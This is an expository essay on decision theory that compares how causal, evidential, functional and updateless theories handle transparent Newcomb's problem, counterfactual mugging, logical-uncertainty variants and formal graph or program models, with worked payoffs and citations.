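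A CDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An EDT agent now does the same, because once she has seen the million, her choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Taking both would only be evidence that the predictor made a mistake. Agents of both types usually find box B empty, and they average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

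EDT's verdict depends on the predictor being fallible. An agent who is certain the predictor never errs gives zero probability to taking both boxes when both are full, so EDT can't evaluate that act. She would take only box B by default and end up rich. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* stipulates a fallible predictor to avoid this complication.

An FDT agent has one output for seeing box B full and another for seeing it empty. She sees it full, so she intervenes on the first output. Let *q* be her credence that she would take both boxes if box B were empty.

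- If the output is "take only B", the predictor fills the box 99% of the time. Otherwise the agent sees an empty box and takes the $1,000 with probability *q*. This is worth $990,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000.
- If the output is "take both", the predictor fills the box by mistake 1% of the time, and the agent gets $1,001,000. Otherwise she sees an empty box. This is worth $10,010 + *q* × $990.

The correct *q* is 1, because the forecast doesn't depend on what she would do with an empty box. The values are then $990,010 and $11,000, so she leaves the thousand. (Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00".)

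A UDT agent also leaves the thousand, because before she saw anything, the policy of taking only box B when it is full looked best. Arbital notes that timeless decision theory, FDT's forerunner, gives the same answer even if the agent updates on what she sees. She reasons that if her algorithm had output "take both", the box would have been empty.

### Changing the predictor's rule

The wording of the rule matters because the agent may act differently when she sees a full box than when she sees an empty one. She therefore has four possible policies, which *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* calls one-boxer, two-boxer, conformist and rebel. The table shows what each policy earns if an infallible predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing box B full, and what it earns if the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing it empty.

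| Policy | Forecast concerns a full box | Forecast concerns an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer: always take only B | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxer: always take both | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Conformist: take only B if it is full, both if it is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Rebel: take both if B is full, only B if it is empty | $0 | $1,001,000 |

CDT and EDT agents are two-boxers under either rule. An FDT agent is a conformist under the first rule and a rebel under the second, in which the predictor forecasts what she would do on seeing box B empty. As a rebel, she takes both boxes when she sees the million, as CDT and EDT agents do. But if the predictor errs and box B is empty, she leaves the $1,000 and gets nothing. With a 99% accurate predictor, this policy averages $990,990. Many people will find leaving the $1,000 when box B is empty harder to accept than leaving it after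 collecting a million. MacAskill's Bomb case, in which the agent dies by following FDT's policy, relies on the same feature.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz uses a simpler rule, under which the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to take only that box. Arbital points out that no predictor can follow this rule for every agent, since a rebel, who takes both boxes if B is full and only B if it is empty, would make any forecast wrong. A conformist, who does the reverse, would make any forecast right. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, excludes rebels and has the predictor leave box B empty for conformists. Only agents who would take just box B whether or not it is full then get the million, so FDT recommends leaving the $1,000 even when box B is empty.

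### Is it the hitchhiker's choice again?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that the transparent problem is equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker because both rewards depend on the same kind of prediction. The driver rescues the hitchhiker if she expects him to give up $1,000 once he is in the city, and the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 once the million is visible. If being left in the desert is worth $0 and being rescued is worth $1,000,000, every outcome for the hitchhiker is $1,000 lower than the corresponding outcome for the agent with the boxes. So in both cases, being someone who gives up the money is worth $979,010 more on average than being someone who keeps it.

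Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. One explanation is moral, that refusing to pay betrays a rescuer. Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that each story makes a different outcome vivid, either the money in the box or death in the desert. They conclude that judgments so sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

We can test the moral explanation by moving the promise from one story to the other. Suppose a driverless car rescues people if its computer forecasts that they will shred $1,000 when they reach the city. The passenger promised nothing, and nobody benefits from the shredding. Once he is safe, destroying the money seems about as strange as leaving it in box A. Now suppose the agent promised to leave the predictor the $1,000, and she then filled box B from her own savings. Taking the $1,000 seems wrong. If most people share these reactions, gratitude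 and promise-keeping explain much of the difference.

A CDT agent who would rather lose $1,000 than break a promise also pays the driver. Schwarz says that if he were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. Such an agent would still take both boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise. Distrusting these judgments wouldn't help FDT much, since the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay would then be unreliable too.

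### Would she have committed herself?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents who knew in advance that they would face the transparent boxes would both commit to leaving the thousand dollars. They say that if making this commitment is rational, then predictably acting as if one had made it should be rational too. An FDT agent acts this way without foresight and without paying to bind herself.

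A CDT agent makes the commitment only before the forecast, as in the opaque problem. Meacham notes that she can therefore never benefit from committing if the forecast was made before her birth. An EDT agent will commit at any time before she looks into box B, because committing is good evidence that the box is full.

In both cases, the reason to commit is gone once the agent sees the million. Committing helped her get a full box, or was evidence that she would, but leaving the thousand now does neither. James Joyce's version of Newcomb's problem, which Greene discusses, makes this especially clear. A psychologist offers you a $1,000 bill. If he predicted that you would refuse it, he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account last Friday. In the transparent version, he also tells you that the million is there, so you know you will keep it whether or not you accept the bill.

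An FDT agent replies that if her procedure accepted the bill, the psychologist would probably have foreseen this and deposited nothing. But she knows that he did deposit the money. Her reply explains why she is glad to be the kind of person who refuses. Someone who takes the bill can still ask what refusing would achieve now. The precommitment argument therefore needs a further reason why the earlier judgment should settle the later choice.

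### Should she look?

Another argument starts from the principle that a rational agent never expects free information to make her worse off. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold that stopped her from seeing whether box B was full. She would take one box with the blindfold and both boxes without it, so it would be worth up to $979,000 to her.

This is true if the predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do, but not if it forecasts what she would do on seeing both boxes full. An EDT agent who knows that she would then take both has reason to think box B is empty, and wearing a blindfold doesn't change that. The argument therefore doesn't apply under the exact rule Yudkowsky and Soares give.

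Frank Arntzenius's betting case, which Meacham describes, raises the same objection to EDT without the boxes. The Yankees win 90% of their games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whichever she hears, because that bet wins more if she is going to win and loses less if she is going to lose. Over ten games, she loses $7 on average. A CDT agent ignores the announcement, bets on the Yankees and wins $7 on average. Without the announcement, the EDT agent would also bet on the Yankees.

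An evidential theorist can reply that the usual proof that free information never hurts assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on the agent's act. EDT drops that assumption, which explains why the principle fails but doesn't make the loss more attractive. The argument also gives a CDT agent no reason to leave the thousand, since that agent would take both boxes with or without the blindfold and so wouldn't pay for one.

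### Who ends up rich?

Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments get their force from a third, that FDT agents leave with more money. In the standard Newcomb's problem, EDT agents can ask CDT agents why they aren't rich. In this version, FDT agents can ask both CDT and EDT agents the same question.

Greene treats the question as one about experimental design. If an experiment varies the act and holds everything else fixed, taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more. If it varies the decision theory that people use, those whose theory recommends leaving the thousand usually earn a million. Greene thinks theories are the right thing to vary, because we don't blame an agent's rationality for losses from false beliefs or bad luck, and it would be odd if rationality itself were another handicap. Greene also rejects the common reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, because the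 predictor rewards anyone she expects to take one box, whatever their reasoning.

In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a post on Ahmed's book, Schwarz replies that comparing winnings is relevant only if people face the same choice. He imagines a dinner at which supporters of CDT choose from a five-star menu, while supporters of EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but this doesn't show that CDT is correct. Someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box also face different choices. Among people who see the million, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more than those who take one.

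Schwarz grants that his way of sorting choices isn't neutral, since it holds fixed whatever the agent can't control. Ahmed sorts them by what the agent knows when she chooses, which favors one-boxing only when box B is opaque. FDT's supporters group together everyone who faces the experiment, whatever they see. Each method favors its user's theory, so Schwarz concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question. He seems right that they can't settle what to do in front of a full box. But they can help decide which theory to give an agent who will face this predictor, and CDT and EDT agents can agree with FDT's supporters about that.

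### Seeing the million in a simulation

To apply the rule, the predictor has to work out how the agent would react to seeing a million that may never be there. She could simulate the agent and show the simulation two full boxes. The prediction then depends on what the agent sees. *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* uses this dependence to question the idea that a one-boxer has to forget that she saw a full box.

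If the simulation has experiences like the agent's, she can't tell whether she is real or simulated, as with the simulated homeowner in XOR blackmail. Seeing a million dollars then doesn't prove that the money is there, and her choice may determine whether the predictor fills the real box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, apply this idea to the opaque version. If the agent gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, the expected value of one-boxing under CDT exceeds that of two-boxing by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

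Causal decision theory (CDT) can recommend one-boxing to an agent who might be a simulation. The main model for this argument leaves out observations, but the reasoning seems to extend to visible boxes. Suppose the predictor runs one perfect simulation, and the simulated agent cares about the real agent's winnings. If she sees both boxes full and is sure that she would take both, she must be the simulation, because the real box B would be empty. Taking both would then cost the real agent the million, so she has reason to take only box B. If she is instead sure that she would take only box B, she sees a full box twice, once in the simulation and once in reality. Suppose she gives each a credence of 50%. Taking only box B gains the real agent $999,000 if she is the simulation, since the real agent would still get $1,000 with box B empty, and loses $1,000 if she is real. Its expected advantage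 is 0.5 × $999,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,000. Only one-boxing is therefore stable under CDT, which recommends it as long as her credence that she is the simulation is above 0.1%.

An EDT agent reaches the same conclusion, because taking both boxes would be evidence that she is a simulation and that the real box is empty.

Telling the agent that she is real doesn't help her, because an accurate predictor would tell the simulation the same thing. But the argument depends on what the simulation wants, since a simulation that cares only about money it can spend itself has no reason to help the real agent. The argument also seems to fail if the predictor forecasts the choice without creating anyone who sees the boxes, for example by proving something about the agent's code. Cooper and her colleagues suggest that even then the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction, because the prediction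 matches whatever she does.

The simulation argument reasons differently from FDT even where the two reach the same verdict. Under the simulation argument, as Cooper and colleagues note, the agent influences either the forecast or the real choice, and she doesn't know which. An FDT agent treats her output as settling both, so she leaves the thousand even if she is certain that she is the real agent and not a simulation.

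## Counterfactual mugging: paying because of a coin that landed the other way

In counterfactual mugging, someone must decide whether to give up money even though she has received nothing and never will. Someone who leaves $1,000 in a transparent box makes a similar sacrifice, but she at least has a million dollars in front of her.

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes a predictor who never lies. He tells an agent that he has just tossed a fair coin. On heads, he would have given her $10,000, but only if he had predicted that she would pay him $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, so he asks for the $100. Nothing else depends on her answer, and she will never meet him again. She first hears of the game after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract beforehand that would penalize her for refusing.

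Before the coin is tossed, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. With an imperfect predictor who is equally accurate about payers and refusers, paying is still the better policy as long as he is right more than 50.5% of the time.

A CDT agent refuses because her payment can't affect the coin or bring her any money. An EDT agent also refuses because she knows the coin landed tails, even though she may regard paying as excellent evidence that she would have won on heads. A UDT agent pays because the policy that looked best before the toss includes paying on tails.

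Whether an FDT agent pays depends on how she handles the observation that the coin landed tails. If she intervenes on her procedure's output for "tails", as in the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares give, the predictor's forecast changes too. But if she has already ruled out heads, the forecast can't affect her payoff, and she only loses $100 by paying. She pays only if she chooses a policy while still treating both outcomes as possible. In 2009, Yudkowsky listed the case among the problems he couldn't solve with timeless decision theory, FDT's forerunner.

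When an FDT agent sees a million in a transparent box, it is probably there because of her decision procedure's output. In counterfactual mugging, the agent is asked to pay only because the coin landed tails, since the predictor asks both agents who would pay and agents who would refuse.

Suppose 100 payers and 100 refusers play, and half the coins in each group land tails. The payers collect $500,000 in total and hand over $5,000, while the refusers get nothing. Yet the payers who hand over $100 receive nothing in return, so each ends up $100 poorer than a refuser whose coin landed the same way.

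### Reasons to pay

One commenter on Nesov's post asks the agent to imagine that the coin had landed heads and the predictor had told her she would get nothing, because he had forecast that she would refuse to pay. She would then wish she were someone who pays. Heads and tails were equally likely, so she should want to be that person, which requires paying on tails. Another commenter replies that the chances are no longer equal.

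A second argument uses a more familiar story. A company sells 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, and one wins $10,000. When only two are left, including the winner, the company's van stops at your house while you are out. Your neighbor Bob buys you one of them, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owed Bob the $100, since he had bought them something worth $5,000. But other commenters point out that you and Bob are old friends and that you want him to do you such favors again. It also isn't clear that he would have kept a winning ticket from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. As with Parfit's hitchhiker, moral feelings may explain much of the reaction.

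Repetition strengthens the case for paying. If the predictor makes ten offers, the $10,000 from one head more than covers nine $100 payments, so a payer ends up behind only if all ten tosses land tails, which has a probability of less than one in a thousand. If the predictor bases later forecasts on a CDT agent's earlier behavior, she also has a reason to pay, since paying $100 today improves her chance of getting $10,000 tomorrow. If he instead reads her decision procedure afresh each time, she always refuses and gets nothing, while a payer averages $49,500 over the ten offers. Nesov excludes both cases by making the offer unique.

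Someone designing an AI system that will face many such offers should also make it pay, because she doesn't yet know how the coins will land. CDT recommends this too, at least if the predictors will examine the system after she builds it. Soares and Fallenstein describe selecting policies as essentially what CDT would prescribe for an agent's own future. But showing that it is rational to build a system that pays doesn't show that the payment itself is rational, just as Parfit could recommend taking the drug without calling the man's raving rational.

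Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, defends a policy-based version of CDT. The agent intervenes on her policy instead of her act, and counts only what the policy causes. In Barnett's version of the mugging, the predictor asks for $5 and the prize is $1,000,000, so paying has an expected value of $499,997.50 before the coin is tossed. Barnett recommends paying but admits to seeing no compelling argument for it in this case. Barnett supports paying indirectly, by arguing that an agent who ignores observations like the coin's result can make a credible promise to Parfit's driver.

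That support is limited, because a hitchhiker whose procedure refused to pay would probably still be in the desert, while an agent who refuses the mugger loses nothing that was still available to her. Someone could therefore pay the driver and refuse the mugger by ignoring only observations that depend on her own procedure.

### The coin has landed

The main objection to paying is that the agent knows which world she is in. Barnett calls this the biggest issue for the policy-based theory and notes that Ralph Wedgwood has built a decision theory on the principle that only the actual situation matters.

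Appealing to a commitment she would have made doesn't answer the objection, because she never made it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who acts as if she had committed to one box usually finds the million. Here, an agent who keeps her $100 learns that she was the kind of agent who refuses, which loses her no money because the coin landed tails.

The dispute may partly concern what the agent wants. A UDT agent can care about both results of the toss in proportion to their prior probabilities, and keep caring about the heads branch after learning that the coin landed tails. Most people probably stop caring about that branch once they know. A commenter on Nesov's follow-up post raises this possibility but is unsure whether human preferences work that way. If they do, a person who refuses to pay and a UDT agent needn't disagree about how to reason.

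Some defenders of paying have tried to remove the objection with a symmetric version, the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The predictor asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if he predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. Someone who would pay on both results ends up $9,900 richer in the actual world however the coin lands, and someone who would refuse on both gets nothing.

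But the symmetric version doesn't show that an agent should ignore the toss. An EDT agent who knows it landed tails can treat her payment as evidence that she would also have paid on heads, just as she treats her own cooperation as evidence of her twin's cooperation. She then pays to get good news about this world, which she can't get in Nesov's version.

The simulation argument that Cooper and colleagues apply to Newcomb's problem can also give a CDT agent a reason to pay in the original case. Suppose that on heads, the predictor forecasts the agent's behavior by simulating her and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent who hears "tails" then can't be sure that it did, because she may be the simulation. If she gives equal credence to being real and being simulated, and would care about the real agent's winnings even as a simulation, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5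 × $100 = $4,950. She should pay if her credence in being simulated is above about 1%. She doesn't need to care about a result she knows didn't happen, because for all she knows the coin landed heads. The argument gives her no reason to pay a predictor who forecasts without a simulation, but a UDT agent would still pay.

### Predictors who reward refusers

A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a second predictor who visits people and, without asking them anything or offering a choice, gives them $10,000 if they would have refused to pay the mugger. If such a predictor is as likely as the mugger, it's unclear why anyone should commit in advance to paying the mugger.

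Let *p* be the probability that the agent meets the second predictor instead of the mugger. A policy of paying is worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000. Refusing is better if *p* is above about 33%. If the two predictors are equally likely, refusing is worth $5,000 and paying $2,475.

One reply is that the mugger is now far more likely to exist than the other predictor, because only the mugger has appeared. But a UDT agent judges policies by the prior she held before learning who had appeared. If she may use the evidence that the mugger exists, a critic can ask why she may not also use the evidence that the coin landed tails. Another reply is that for every predictor who secretly rewards refusing, there might be one who secretly rewards paying, so they cancel out. The choice then depends on the mugger's offer, but only if the prior gives him more weight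 than any surplus of predictors who reward refusing.

Frauds raise a similar problem. Barnett considers a psychologist who tosses a coin until it lands tails and then asks for the money, and answers that this is a different decision problem, in which the policy-based theory recommends refusing. An agent who can't tell the two problems apart has to estimate how common frauds are. With Nesov's stakes, for every honest request there is on average one honest toss that lands heads and pays $10,000, so she should pay only if more than 1% of the people who ask are honest.

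Changing the stakes also tests the policy argument. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount, she should pay $9,000 for an even chance of having won $10,000, though far fewer people would want to. One of Nesov's commenters supposes that on heads, the predictor would have explained how to build a friendly artificial general intelligence, and on tails, he asks the agent to murder 15 people. Another answers that she is more likely to have gone insane than to have received such an offer. This is a good practical reason to refuse, but it doesn't address what to do if the offer is genuine. The same commenter became less uneasy after imagining a world where such predictors are well known and everyone faces similar choices.

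### Keeping quiet about a low card

Garrabrant's *Counterfactual Mugging Poker Game* describes a version with two players. Player A draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Player B. B then states a probability *p* that the card is high, and A loses *p*² dollars. B's payoffs reward an honest estimate. Suppose B can predict A's policy but can't read her face after she has seen the card.

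| A's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only a low card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Show every card | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Suppose A draws a low card. Showing it would cut her loss from 25 cents to nothing, so CDT and EDT agents show it. But if B expects A to show low cards, he can infer from her silence that the card is high. By keeping quiet, A gives up 25 cents, but the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a high card. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, treats the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging and says UDT can keep the secret.

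The game makes paying look less foolish, because people recognize the value of not answering even harmless questions. If a press officer denies every false rumor, her "no comment" becomes an admission. But she will face more questions later, so she has an ordinary causal reason to stay silent. Garrabrant's player plays only once, so a skeptic can still advise her to show the low card.

### A digit of pi instead of a coin

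In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi that the agent doesn't know. The 10,000th decimal digit is 8, and the predictor asks for $100 because the digit is even. He says that if it had been odd, he would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid on an even digit. Nesov wants to undermine the intuition that replacing the coin matters because a coin could have landed either way and a digit of pi couldn't have been different.

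The predictor's task is harder than before. Suppose the game concerns the 10,001st digit, which is 5. To decide whether to award the prize, he has to predict what the agent would do if she found that the digit was even, which she never will if she calculates correctly. If he simply runs a program that pays only when the digit is odd, he will see it pay and might wrongly conclude that it would also pay if the digit were even.

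Nesov's predictor edits the program instead. He finds the step that determines whether the digit is odd, replaces its result with "even", and runs the rest. The program then keeps its money and fails the test. Nesov argues that we do the same with a coin when we replace the agent's information about the toss and leave the rest of her reasoning alone.

A commenter asks what the predictor should do if the question is whether 1 is even. It seems that "what you would do if 1 were even" has no objective answer, and that the result depends on how the predictor edits the program. An agent who knew his method could rewrite its own code to get the favorable result. One reply is that the digit enters the program at one place, whereas the oddness of 1 affects nearly everything, so the edit gets gradually harder from the first case to the second. Instead of editing the program, the predictor could tell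 the agent that the digit is even. That test has a definite result, but an agent who checks the digit will discover the lie.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* (2012) suggest comparing the lengths of proofs. If the digit is odd, one can prove both "if it is even, she pays" and "if it is even, she refuses", because anything follows from a false premise. The predictor would accept whichever statement has the much shorter proof. One objection is that if the digit is easy to prove odd, both statements have short proofs, and the agent shouldn't lose the prize for that.

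*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tries to score mathematical theories that may be inconsistent. A theory's score is the chance that it satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement, and a statement gets the score of the highest-scoring theory that contains it. The method has problems when the predictor must evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

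Even if the predictor can do his part, the agent has to choose which earlier state of uncertainty to decide from. Someone who gives the millionth digit a 50% chance of being odd would want a program to pay later, even after it has processed a proof that the digit is even. Once the proof is known, this can look like paying because 2 + 2 = 4. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* concludes that consistency seems to require the program to keep the same prior over mathematical claims after the answer has become obvious.

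That is hard to accept, and there must be some limit, because nobody would agree beforehand to pay if 1 = 1. If one engineer has looked up the digit and found it to be even, and another hasn't looked, the first should build a program that refuses and the second a program that pays. The two programs could later read the same proof and act differently because their builders knew different things. One participant in the discussion concludes that logical discoveries break UDT's assumptions and that the agent probably shouldn't pay. An agent who can simulate the predictor faces the same uncertainty about how much to calculate before fixing a policy.

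Part of the difficulty disappears if the predictor chooses the question at random. He could pick the digit's position by lot, or toss a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit costs the agent money. She is then uncertain about an ordinary random event, so the case is no stranger than the original.

### Which beliefs come first

Every theory that recommends paying needs a set of beliefs from which to judge policies. Meacham gives the most explicit account in his cohesive decision theory, which he developed for agents who do badly because they can't bind themselves. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent might face. Its value is

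CoEU(*CS*) = Σ *ic*(*w* : *CS*) × *iu*(*w*),

where *w* ranges over possible worlds, *iu* is the agent's initial utility function, and *ic*(*w* : *CS*) is her initial credence in *w* on the supposition that she follows strategy *CS*. The supposition can be causal or evidential. She then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation. If her initial credences leave the toss open, she should pay the mugger.

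Unlike Bratman's and Gauthier's theories, this one doesn't require her to have made a plan or a commitment. She still uses what she has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to someone who knows the coin landed tails and someone who knows it landed heads. She uses her current credences to work out which part of the strategy applies, but they don't affect which strategy is best. One objection is that she should do what seems reasonable by her current credences. Meacham answers that this begs the question if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory recommends.

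Meacham considers three ways to fix an agent's initial credences. They could be the first credences she ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to choose her first rather than her last. They could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. He prefers "ur-priors", the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Philosophers who think evidence determines a single correct credence will give every agent the same ur-priors, and others will let them vary. He also offers a version that uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been.

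Barnett objects that Meacham doesn't explain why an ideally rational agent should use her ur-priors, and that abandoning her evidence discards facts that matter to the decision. Under policy-based CDT, the agent uses her current credences but ignores observations of events that happen between the origin of her policy and her act. Barnett dates the policy's origin to the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements the agent's decision procedure, such as the source code or a full specification on a whiteboard.

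These theories come apart if the coin landed tails before the agent existed, and the predictor forecasts her choice during her lifetime.

| Theory | Beliefs used to judge policies | Does she pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesive theory with first credences | Those she began life with | Yes, unless she began life knowing the result |
| Cohesive theory with ur-priors | Those she ought to have without evidence | Yes |
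| Barnett's policy-based CDT | Current ones, ignoring events since her procedure originated | Apparently not |
| UDT | The prior her designer gave her | Yes, unless the designer built in the result |

Barnett's rule has the advantage of specifying a definite time, though it seems odd that whether to pay should depend on whether someone tossed a coin the day before or the day after a programmer finished her code. Ur-priors avoid this oddity, but nobody has defined them precisely enough to settle how likely a mugger is compared with a predictor who rewards refusers.

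UDT leaves the choice of prior to the designer, who can be ignorant or mistaken. *Embedded Agency* adds that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation. An agent who first hears of such games when the predictor asks for her $100 has no policy for them. She has to work out what she would have thought of the offer before the toss, which means deciding how much of what she knows to ignore besides the result of the toss.

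## Writing the cases as graphs, programs and logic

The story of Newcomb's problem leaves out the predictor's method, so two people can assume different methods without noticing. Anyone who writes a formal model has to choose one before calculating anything. Decision theorists have written the problem as a causal graph, as a computer program and as a set of claims about what programs can prove, and each form makes explicit a different choice that the story leaves open.

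### Newcomb's problem as a graph

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, use a small graph that is enough to separate EDT from CDT. It has a hidden state *s* (whether the opaque box is full), the agent's act *a* and the outcome *e*. Arrows run from the state to the act and the outcome, and from the act to the outcome. The graph splits the probability of any combination into one factor for each node:

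P(*s*, *a*, *e*) = P(*s*) × P(*a* given *s*) × P(*e* given *s*, *a*)

Intervening on the act deletes the middle factor, so CDT weights the states by P(*s*). EDT keeps that factor and weights the states by P(*s* given *a*). With a predictor who errs 1% of the time, EDT gives the figures calculated earlier. If the agent starts out 50% confident that the box is full, CDT values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000. (Everitt and colleagues print $500,500 for two-boxing in one place, but their own formula and a later table give $501,000.)

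The arrow from the contents of the box to the act stands in for whatever produced both the forecast and the act, since a full box doesn't make anyone take one box. This is enough for EDT, which uses only the correlation, and for CDT, which uses only the fact that the act doesn't cause the contents. Yudkowsky and Soares note that their argument that CDT two-boxes depends on their graph only for that causal independence, so any other formal version of CDT that respects it will also two-box.

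The choice of hidden state still matters. Suppose a modeller drops the box's contents from the hidden state and lets chance produce the million after the act, with a probability of 99% for one-boxers and 1% for two-boxers. The probability of each outcome given each act is unchanged, so EDT still one-boxes. But a CDT agent now has no contents to hold fixed, so she one-boxes too. As a causal theorist will point out, the second model describes a different story, in which the act influences the money, but an observer who recorded only choices and winnings couldn't distinguish the two. Everitt and colleagues know of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

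FDT can't use this graph, because the graph has no node for the agent's procedure. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) shows what to add by applying three theories to one network. EDT uses the network as it stands. CDT cuts the arrows into the decision node. Timeless decision theory adds a logical node above the decision node to represent the agent's computation, then treats the logical node as the decision and cuts the arrows into that node instead. In Newcomb's problem, this makes the forecast change with the act, as it does under FDT.

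*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) takes a more general approach, which gives each ordinary variable a companion representing the rule that sets its value. The companion of the agent's act represents her decision rule. CDT's formula doesn't mention the companions, so a CDT agent can ignore them, while an FDT agent intervenes on her decision rule. The companions also make it possible to define updatelessness by the kind of question the agent asks of the graph.

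All of this assumes that someone has drawn the graph. Soares and Fallenstein argue that this is hard even for CDT, which needs a single node for the act. Many transistors produce a real machine's act, and a graph with one node for the act may leave out an important side effect, such as the machine overheating when a decision takes a lot of computing. A graph with a node for the agent's algorithm is harder to draw, because the modeller also has to recognize the same algorithm elsewhere, perhaps written in another programming language. If an opponent copies the agent's choice only 80% of the time and otherwise reverses it, the opponent's node also needs an arrow from a source of randomness.

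### Agents who choose more than once

Real agents choose repeatedly, so Everitt and colleagues extend EDT and CDT to sequences of choices. EDT then splits into two theories, depending on what the agent treats as evidence. In action-evidential decision theory she conditions on her next act alone, while in policy-evidential decision theory she conditions on everything she plans to do for the rest of her life.

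CDT has only one extension to sequential decisions. An agent who intervenes on her future acts cuts the arrows into them, so those acts give her no evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that her probabilities for the next observation are the same whether she fixes one act or her whole policy.

In one of their examples, an agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. A CDT agent is indifferent to looking, and both kinds of EDT agent refuse to look, like the EDT agent who would pay for a blindfold. The action-evidential agent doesn't count looking itself as evidence about the box, so she values looking at $501,000 and would pay up to $489,000 to avoid it. The policy-evidential agent treats her plan to look and then two-box as evidence that the box is empty, so she values the plan at $11,000 and would pay up to $979,000 to avoid it.

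In another example, before the forecast, the agent can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines her $2,000 if she takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs and ends up with $700,000. EDT agents of both kinds decline, since they expect $990,000 from one-boxing without it.

The two kinds of EDT agent act differently in a version of the smoking lesion. Half the population has a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and later makes them ill. When they meet a kitten, infected people pet it 80% of the time and healthy people 20%. Petting is worth 1, illness is worth −10, and a doctor can remove the parasite beforehand for a fee of 4. Someone who skips the doctor will certainly meet a kitten if she is healthy, but has a 20% chance of meeting one if she is infected.

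No EDT agent would pet the kitten. The action-evidential agent values skipping the doctor at about −4.3, so she pays the fee. The policy-evidential agent takes into account that she wouldn't pet a kitten, which is a sign of health, so she values skipping the doctor at about −3.5 and stays at home.

That second figure depends on a detail of the model unrelated to kittens. Most infected people who skip the doctor fall ill without meeting a kitten. The model then gives them one more choice, which has no consequences, and assigns each option a probability of 50%. Conditioning on a complete plan therefore halves the weight of these bad histories. If there were only one option at that point, the same formula would value skipping the doctor at about −5.1, and both kinds of EDT agent would go to the doctor. So the case shows that the two theories are distinct, but not that the policy-evidential agent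 skips the doctor for the reason in the story.

### The world as a program

A program can represent the predictor without any arrows. Here the world is a function that calls the agent's code and returns her winnings:

```
world():
    if agent() is "one-box" then box = 1,000,000 else box = 0
    if agent() is "one-box" then return box
    else return box + 1,000
```

The first call is the forecast and the second is the act. Since both run the same code, they always match. For a predictor who looks only at eye colour, the first line instead checks the agent's eye colour without calling her code. Anyone writing the program therefore has to decide which predictor they mean.

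When comparing actions, a CDT agent varies only the result of the second call, while an FDT agent varies both results together. The program doesn't settle which agent is right, because a causal theorist can accept every line of it and still say that the first call is over by the time the second runs.

### Which call is hers?

The agent's code runs in two places, and she may be unable to tell which run is hers. A CDT agent who thinks she may be the predictor's simulation has a reason to one-box, as the section on transparent boxes explained. Cooper and colleagues use this uncertainty to reconcile CDT with the policy that looks best ex ante. They judge policies by EDT's standard, conditioning on the policy itself.

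The idea is harder to apply when the predictor is fallible. Suppose the predictor is right 75% of the time because she begins by tossing a coin. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, she fills the box or leaves it empty at random. An agent facing the boxes could be the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails or the simulation. Thirders give each possibility a credence of 1/3. Halfers give heads and tails 1/2 each, then split the credence in tails equally between the real agent and the simulation, so the simulation gets 1/4. CDT recommends one-boxing on either view, with an expected advantage of about $332,667 for a thirder and $249,250 for a halfer.

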